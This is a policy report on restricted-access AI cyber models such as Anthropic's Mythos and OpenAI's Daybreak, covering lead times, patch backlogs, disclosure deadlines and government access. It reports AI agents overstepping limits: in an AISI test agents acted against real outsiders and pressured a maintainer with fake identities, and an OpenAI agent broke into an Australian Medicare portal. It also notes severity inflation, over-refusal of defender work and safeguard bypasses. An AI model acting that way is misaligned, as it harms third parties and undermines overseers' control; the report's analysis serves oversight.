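Attackers also move quickly after they break in. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) describes criminals who exploit known flaws before most operators have installed the fix. Healthcare organisations were among the hardest hit. The criminals often stole data and deployed ransomware within days of breaking in, and sometimes within 24 hours. These times start at the break-in, so they measure how long victims have to respond and can't be compared with Mandiant's figure.

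Most break-ins still use old flaws. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it described were new, and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that "there's nothing new under the sun here". But an old flaw becomes more dangerous when an agent can cheaply search thousands of companies for it. A small firm that once escaped attack because no skilled criminal had time for it can no longer count on being overlooked.

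### How much lead time defenders have

The best estimate is that a leading restricted model in 2026 has a lead time of four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent is released. This estimate is based on a few models and one institute's tests. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. An unusually large jump by a closed model could also lengthen the gap again. Attackers need additional time to put a new model to use, but the spread of Artex suggests this takes weeks rather than months.

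Defenders' head start could shrink to weeks or disappear if attackers don't have to wait for an open model. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude itself, and illegal resellers offer access to closed models. A rival company may also release a model with similar abilities and weaker checks.

Defenders admitted late have only the rest of the lead time to patch. If the lead time is seven months, or about 210 days, an operator admitted after three months has about 120 days left. That is longer than the 43 days the median organisation in Verizon's study took to patch a flaw fully, but shorter than the median of 181 days that fixes took for the Pixel phones in Shehada and Qian's study. If the lead time is only four months, the same operator has about 30 days, which is too short for either.

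## Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and all eleven partners Anthropic named were American. By October, security teams and independent researchers could apply to use a newer Mythos model. Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

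### The first fifty organisations

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three cases that maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

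Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it had no safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. It instead named eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. All eleven are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them or give their countries. The early users included the Pentagon, according to Tech Brew.

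Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which had handled Log4Shell.

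For the first five weeks, partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme, with no general permission to share even those useful to a foreign regulator. Tech Brew reported that some partners had asked for this confidentiality. In mid-May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026).

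Britain had only evaluation access. Besides the simulated company network, AISI gave the model capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025. As a trusted tester, AISI can also switch off a developer's filters against misuse, so it sees abilities that ordinary users don't. But no British bank or hospital was among the named partners that could use the model for defence.

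### From selected partners to open applications

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. The April rule for choosing partners had referred only to critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer one: a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

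Counting the people at risk is a sensible way to choose among maintainers, because a fix in widely used code protects many people at once. It works less well for operators. No EU country has 100 million people, so a water company that serves only one of them could never reach that figure, yet its failure could be a national emergency. The figure described most partners and was not a strict minimum, so Anthropic could make exceptions, but a small country could not know whether its most important operators would qualify.

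A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders, but a US export order forced it to withdraw the model after three days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Once access had resumed, Anthropic looked for ways to let more people benefit from the model without prompting it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Security companies were to build the model into their own products in the same way.

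Until October, only some vetted American organisations could directly use the next model, Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security workers less restricted versions of weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work, so a defender who needs to test an exploit has to apply. The merged scheme has three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

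| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | The riskiest authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

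Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes conditions that become stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires proof of identity and secure logins. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic logs user activity by default to detect misuse.

The published criteria do not mention nationality, and a British testing firm can qualify through CHECK, a British government accreditation. However, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". American officials would therefore help decide whether a French grid operator gets the access it needs to run the most dangerous tests on its own network. Anthropic says that most critical infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, which limits how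 many allied organisations the joint review affects.

Groups admitted earlier had more lead time before November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that performed about as well as Mythos 5, became available to download. By then the launch partners had been using a Mythos model for about seven months, and the June entrants for about five. Business customers had been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 for two or three months. A security team that joined in October had a month or two, about as long as the median organisation in Verizon's study needs to fully patch a single flaw.

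### From a finding to an installed fix

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the dashboard's totals for 22 May, which can be compared with those for 2 November. The other May figures come from Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
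|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,587, counting only those the model rated serious | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of reported flaws without a known fix grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

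The true backlog is probably smaller. Outside security firms check many findings before Anthropic reports them, but 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without that check, and some may be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. The confirmed total, by contrast, looks better than it is. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because no attacker could reach the code.

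Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked the figures in about September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the dashboard claimed 421 fixed flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed only 202. Claude also overstated the severity of its findings. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainer accepted one of the five flaws Claude reported.

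In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to having to take Anthropic's word for its results. He accepted that the model was finding flaws, some of them dangerous, but noted that almost none had a fix and called the missing details "a big problem". Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding, a string of characters that is calculated from the full description but reveals nothing about the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that anyone installed the fix.

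Less is public about the partners' own products. In the first month, partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. By October the programme had found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026). No matching count of fixes is available. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, which suggests at least some partners were fixing flaws quickly.

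The best measure of security gained would be the number of installed fixes, which nobody has published. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, encryption software that runs on billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The wolfSSL developers fixed it, but the companies that build wolfSSL into their devices still have to ship the new version to their customers.

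### Why fixing became the bottleneck

A model can search thousands of projects at once, but people have to reproduce each flaw it finds, judge its severity, check that nobody has fixed it already and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report and change the code without breaking anything. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

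Companies fix their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its scanning tool for businesses, customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. The two figures cover different kinds of flaws, and nobody independently checked the business total. Still, the gap is large, and Anthropic plausibly attributes it to companies being able to change their own code directly, while volunteers have to work through reports from strangers.

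Anthropic will give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. It currently waits 90 days after reporting a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Once a fix is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days.

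The reason is that the 90-day norm was based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay secret for months. Anthropic no longer believes this, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Outside evidence supports Anthropic's view. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. Defenders made these discoveries, but an attacker with a similar model could make them too.

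A shorter deadline could still harm users if maintainers can't meet it. Suppose a maintainer fixes one flaw every two weeks. If ten serious flaws arrive together, the maintainer can fix two within 30 days, and the other eight become public without a fix. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace before it sends many reports to one project, suggesting fixes where it can, and offering a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows more time for unusually complex flaws. By November some serious flaws had passed even the 90-day deadline without a public report, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

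### Whether to admit more finders

If maintainers are the bottleneck, another organisation that searches the same open-source code adds little. It will find some flaws that others have already reported and add the rest to the backlog. Each additional organisation also raises the risk of a leak. The backlog is therefore a good argument against admitting organisations mainly to search other people's software.

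It's a poor argument against admitting organisations that can fix what they find. A German software company that scans its own products does not add to the queue of a volunteer maintainer in another country. Operators can also use the model for work other than finding new flaws. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and a hospital could use such a model to look for badly configured machines or signs of an intruder.

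Another approach is to help maintainers fix flaws faster. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team that helps critical open-source projects respond to flaws, according to *Policy Pulse*. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to groups that fix open-source software. In October, it started OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explained that projects have to opt in because the service sends them the model's reports without human review. Skipping review avoids a delay, but maintainers have to sort out the false alarms. Anthropic has exempted these unreviewed reports from the new deadlines.

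On 8 October, six months after launching Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the project had not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and began a separate programme for the operators of power grids, water systems and transport. The company sends engineers to work with the operators on site and pays for this slow work, which the model had not replaced.

### Unauthorised users on the first day

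Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos despite the restrictions since the launch on 7 April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and no evidence to the contrary has emerged.

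The leak did not come from any of the 50 organisations Anthropic had chosen, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. The leak also weakens a supposed advantage of gated models over shared secrets, which is that access can be revoked, because a company can cut off only the users it notices. This group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch, when Bloomberg published its story, and a hostile intelligence service would have been more secretive.

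### A British test that reached real people

In an authorised test in July, AISI gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it.

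The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. AISI attributed the behaviour partly to its own choices. Some instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the tests within about an hour. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic called its model's conduct severe.

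AISI is an experienced government tester and one of the safest recipients a company could choose, so the incident is a warning about every other recipient. Vetting can establish that a user is honest, but not that the user will control the model. Many organisations admitted to test their own networks will be less skilled than AISI and will also need to turn off some safeguards. The limits on outgoing connections that Anthropic now requires for its two higher tiers directly address this danger. AISI is adding similar limits and live monitoring, and companies should probably require both from official testers too.

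### Choosing customers and peers

Many of the launch partners had business ties with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access to the best model could help them compete with rivals, including European ones. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in deciding who gets access, because its customers' competitors urgently need the model too.

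Anthropic has not answered this criticism directly. It came closest in June, when it said it had chosen partners based on the harm an attack on their code could cause. It also promised to expand further in the United States and overseas, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best cyber tools. At the launch, it had suggested that an independent body might later run such work.

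The defence is convincing for most of the named partners. Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation would be near the top of any list of maintainers whose fixes protect the most people. The defence is less convincing for JPMorganChase, which mainly operates software rather than maintaining it, and it can't be checked for the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. SAP in Germany and Samsung in South Korea also maintain software that people use around the world. If Anthropic included them among the 40, its early choice was more international than it looked. If it did not, it passed over foreign maintainers with as good a claim as some of the American partners.

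### How far the fixes protected other countries

Countries without access benefited most when a flaw was in widely used software that updates automatically. When Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, the new version protected users in Kenya and Poland as well as the United States. Foreign maintainers also received findings without joining the programme. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes several in LibreOffice, a free office suite whose foundation is in Germany.

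The benefit is less certain where each organisation has to install the fix itself. The same list includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, a health data system developed at the University of Oslo and used by health ministries in many poorer countries. Publishing the flaw helps ministries that update their servers promptly, but it may increase the danger to the others for a while, because attackers can now study both the flaw and the fix.

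Fixes to shared software do not protect code that only one country uses, such as a tax authority's own system or a bank's payment software. The owner has to search that code for vulnerabilities, and owners without access had to use a weaker model or wait. Nobody has measured how many attacks Glasswing's fixes prevented in any country, with or without access. The public figures support only the conclusion that excluded countries received the fixes to common software but had to protect their own systems without the tool the first partners were using.

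## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In mid-April 2026, about a week after Anthropic named its Glasswing partners, OpenAI opened a cyber model to defenders through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI verifies who applicants are and what they plan to do, then lets those it approves make requests that the public model refuses. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), whereas Glasswing had started with about 50 organisations. American agencies still came first, followed by the rest of the Five Eyes and then other allies.

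### One flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI uses two safeguards to keep ordinary users from a model's hacking skills. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and separate software screens conversations and blocks those that look like attacks. Both can also block legitimate work, because defenders often have to attack a repaired system to check that the fix works.

Trusted access relaxes these safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they have in mind, and may ask for verification. Since June, users of the most permissive models have also needed phishing-resistant logins, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI keeps monitoring users after approving them.

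In May the scheme had three levels. OpenAI illustrated them with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run code on a website's server. In OpenAI's example, a user first asks for a working exploit, as a defender might to test a fix, and then asks to try it on a live website.

- **Ordinary GPT-5.5** refuses to write the exploit. It may offer a scanner for vulnerable versions, or rules for spotting attacks in server logs.
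- **GPT-5.5 with trusted access** writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It refuses to attack the live website and offers to check the user's own systems without exploiting them.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** writes a tool to attack the live website and takes control of the test server to show that the exploit works.

Nothing in the second request shows that the user owns the website or has permission to attack it, so safety at the top level depends on OpenAI vetting the right people beforehand and noticing abuse afterwards.

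The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less. OpenAI restricted who could use this more permissive version, whereas Anthropic kept its whole model from the public. As a result, anyone who tricked the public GPT-5.5 into ignoring its safeguards got roughly the same skills as an approved user. GPT-5.5-Cyber became more capable than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI updated it in June. The new version scored 39.5% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

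### The present tiers and their refusals

Since August the scheme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed a set of advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

| Access | Model tested | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
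| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the screening software | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to attacks, checking fixes | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests | 95.0% |

The test contains only the kind of request that Red is meant for, so Blue's very poor result doesn't reflect its usefulness for other work. Blue members can do most everyday defensive work, and OpenAI recommends that most teams start with Blue.

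OpenAI's earlier model often frustrated approved users. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model until August, completed only 57.3% of the requests in the test, and OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had met persistent refusals. Many defenders had the same trouble with other companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The test doesn't measure false refusals exactly, because OpenAI chose the requests and did not say how often real defenders make them.

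In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber provides it and the other models refuse. A team hired to test a company's defences has a good reason to ask for this tool, but a thief could use it to enter a victim's accounts. Both might word the request identically, so only the user's identity and permission can distinguish them.

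On 5 November OpenAI introduced a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it had trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Every organisation in the Red tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets a further requirement for GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks if attackers got access to it.

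### From US agencies to NATO

On 21 April OpenAI demonstrated its first model of this kind, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 people who defend US federal agencies. It also briefed state governments, and that week it began briefing the other Five Eyes governments so that they could sign up. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). For other allies, OpenAI's action plan from the same month, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), promised only to extend access to "trusted democratic allies and partners" over time.

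About three weeks later, OpenAI offered access to the European Union. European finance officials were already pressing Anthropic to let local organisations use Mythos, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026). Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026) reports that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in a letter to the European Commission. He called it the EU Cyber Action Plan. It covered companies, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office, according to Quartz (2026).

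Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens of other European companies had already used GPT-5.5 without having to wait for the Commission, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. The Commission wanted access so that it could "follow deployment of the model very closely". That purpose is supervisory and closer to evaluation access, whereas a telecoms company can use the model to repair its own network.

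By 22 June OpenAI had trusted access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* adds Poland. OpenAI described its work with Britain separately, as a growing partnership on cyber issues and testing. New Zealand was missing, although it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Membership therefore brought an early briefing but did not determine which countries got a formal partnership first.

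In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help poorly funded defenders, again starting with American ones. It planned to extend the support to partner countries in the following weeks. On 23 September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national incident team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

By November, NATO's Communications and Information Agency was giving the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models. NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). France's national cyber agency and agencies in Germany and Poland also had access.

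The token count measures how much text the models processed and is only weak evidence that NATO's networks became safer. The European agencies have published better evidence. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the incident team for those institutions, also used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws from that review and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84.

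Poland's incident response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. The team's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real devices. MikroTik, a Latvian company, released fixes that its customers in any country can install, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

### Access through a security vendor

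A small hospital rarely employs anyone who could safely run an AI model that attacks its network. In its April plan, OpenAI proposed to reach such organisations through intermediaries, including large security vendors and firms that monitor clients' networks. On 22 June, OpenAI started the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program with 28 companies, including CrowdStrike, IBM, France's Capgemini and Britain's Sophos.

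Until then, approved organisations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios. Ordinary Daybreak members still may not resell their access or build it into a service for outsiders, but the partners may.

If the hospital hires one of these partners, the partner's software sends the hospital's code, settings or security alerts to the model. The partner's analysts check the answer, and the hospital gets a list of changes to make. The hospital needs no OpenAI account and never prompts the model itself.

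The programme grew quickly over the summer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major vendors in August. By then partners could also use the Red models in work for customers, such as penetration tests, according to a press release in Pipeline. Amazon's cloud service also began offering both tiers, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). By September partners had more than 35 products and services that used the models.

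Working through vendors saves OpenAI a great deal of vetting. If each of the first 28 partners served 500 small customers, OpenAI could reach 14,000 organisations by checking 28 companies. A vendor's specialists can also recognise a false alarm or stop an agent that goes wrong, which a hospital with two IT staff can't do reliably. But the hospital still has to schedule the downtime and install the fix.

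In exchange, the hospital comes to depend on companies it may never deal with. If OpenAI suspends the vendor because one employee abused the model, every customer loses the service. The US government can also interrupt the service, and it has already persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The vendor also accumulates lists of its customers' unfixed flaws, which a thief would value for the same reason they would value a government's store of flaws.

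The partners' competitors also come to depend on OpenAI's approval. A small security firm in Riga without it may lose customers to an approved multinational, even if the firm knows local hospitals better. The risk of a sudden cut-off is easier to reduce, because a vendor can design its product to work with several companies' models. NATO's communications agency is keeping that option open. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said that data on the agency's use of the models would help it "evaluate competing solutions".

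### Whether small operators use it

The $1 billion programme gives priority to organisations that vendors and AI companies tend to neglect, such as water and electricity utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It offers subsidised access, training and technical help. OpenAI wants recipients to use the support within six months, or by about March 2027. The $1 billion figure depends partly on the prices OpenAI sets for its models, so it is a poor guide to how much help a utility will receive.

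Some small operators have already benefited. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use and technical help. Teams reviewed their code and settings, developed fixes and confirmed that they worked, without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, to train an initial group of local government and water system staff.

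There is little evidence of take-up beyond these cases. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together serve more than half of the US population, attended a September meeting, but their attendance doesn't show that they use a model. OpenAI did not break down its 2,000 approvals by size of organisation. The users it mentioned were cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement bodies, which are not the ones most in need of a subsidy. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees applicants neither funding nor access to a model.

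Six months is also a short time for an understaffed water company to apply, learn the tool, sort through its findings and then repair old equipment. Training and on-site staff may therefore help the company more than free tokens.

### The case for breadth and the case for a small circle

In its April plan, OpenAI argued for broad access on the grounds that attackers already have useful models and don't need the best ones, and that better models will spread soon whatever American companies do. Keeping most defenders waiting while a few get ready would therefore waste the lead time. Evidence since April supports this argument, as open-weight models are only months behind the best models.

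Broad access also reaches people who can repair what they find. Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for scanning and fixing code, covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and the system automatically classified about 500,000 more as fixed. OpenAI did not say how many were serious, and it did not have outsiders check the count. But the figures are consistent with Anthropic's experience with its business customers.

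OpenAI took a more careful approach to open-source projects. Its Patch the Planet programme pays security researchers to check findings and remove duplicates before maintainers see them. More than 30 projects signed up, including curl and Python. An initial five-day effort produced hundreds of possible issues and dozens of accepted patches.

The argument for a small circle is that adding organisations increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance each month of having an account stolen. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a given month is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 2,000 organisations, it is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The 0.1% rate is invented, but a scheme as large as Daybreak has to plan for stolen accounts.

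Tiers are sensible because they limit what a thief gets from a stolen account. A stolen Blue account completes barely more of OpenAI's advanced requests than a public one, although it could still help a thief find new flaws. A stolen Red account is much more dangerous, so the argument for limiting access to a few users is strongest there. OpenAI's conduct suggests it agrees. In August it delayed its next general model, Astra, after tests found critical hacking abilities, and in November it gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers. Anthropic instead widened access in October by opening its Mythos models to applicants. The two companies now run fairly similar schemes, with many users in the lower tiers and few at the top.

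No case of an approved user attacking someone through Daybreak has become public. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because OpenAI holds the records and a careful spy would try to look like a legitimate tester.

Honest users can also lose control of a model, as AISI did in July. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak users to turn on automatic review of risky actions and recommends running the models in isolated environments. OpenAI would be wise to require limits on outgoing connections for Red, as Anthropic does for its higher tiers.

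### A late warning to Australia

Vetting outside users does not restrict a company's own agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

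OpenAI had named Australia as a trusted access partner that same June. The partnership was meant to help Australian defenders find weaknesses before attackers did, but for about three months the Australian government did not know that an agent had already exploited one. OpenAI either discovered the breach late, which means its monitoring failed, or knew earlier and failed to warn an ally. In both cases, the delay kept Australian officials from fixing the weakness sooner and checking whether other intruders had used it.

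It is unclear whether Europe's 24-hour reporting rule would have helped, because the agent broke into someone else's system, not an OpenAI product. An access agreement could fill this gap. In return for the checks it imposes on an ally's defenders, an AI company could promise to tell that country's cyber agency within a day of learning that one of its agents has broken into a system there.

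## The US export order of June 2026 and the G7 talks on trusted partners

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to share their models early for voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off worldwide. American organisations were the first to regain access to the stronger model. Leaders of the Group of Seven (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) discussed access for "trusted partners" that month, but no such scheme has become public.

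### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design the review. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

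The order does not define a trusted partner. It also sets no limit on how long the partners may keep a model to themselves, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out. The order's 30-day period comes before a model is released to the partners. Some press reports described it as a review before public release, but the public could wait much longer. The order mentions no allied government or foreign company, so it leaves open whether a German grid operator, for example, could be a partner.

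American operators get more attention. The Department of Homeland Security must help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The partners Anthropic named in April included no operators of this kind.

The order also directs the Treasury to form a vulnerability clearinghouse with the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency. AI companies and infrastructure operators may choose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate searches, check reported vulnerabilities, and rank and distribute fixes. That could relieve overloaded maintainers. But the order has no rule for notifying foreign maintainers or foreign incident teams of vulnerabilities, and it gives a central role to the NSA, which also exploits unfixed flaws.

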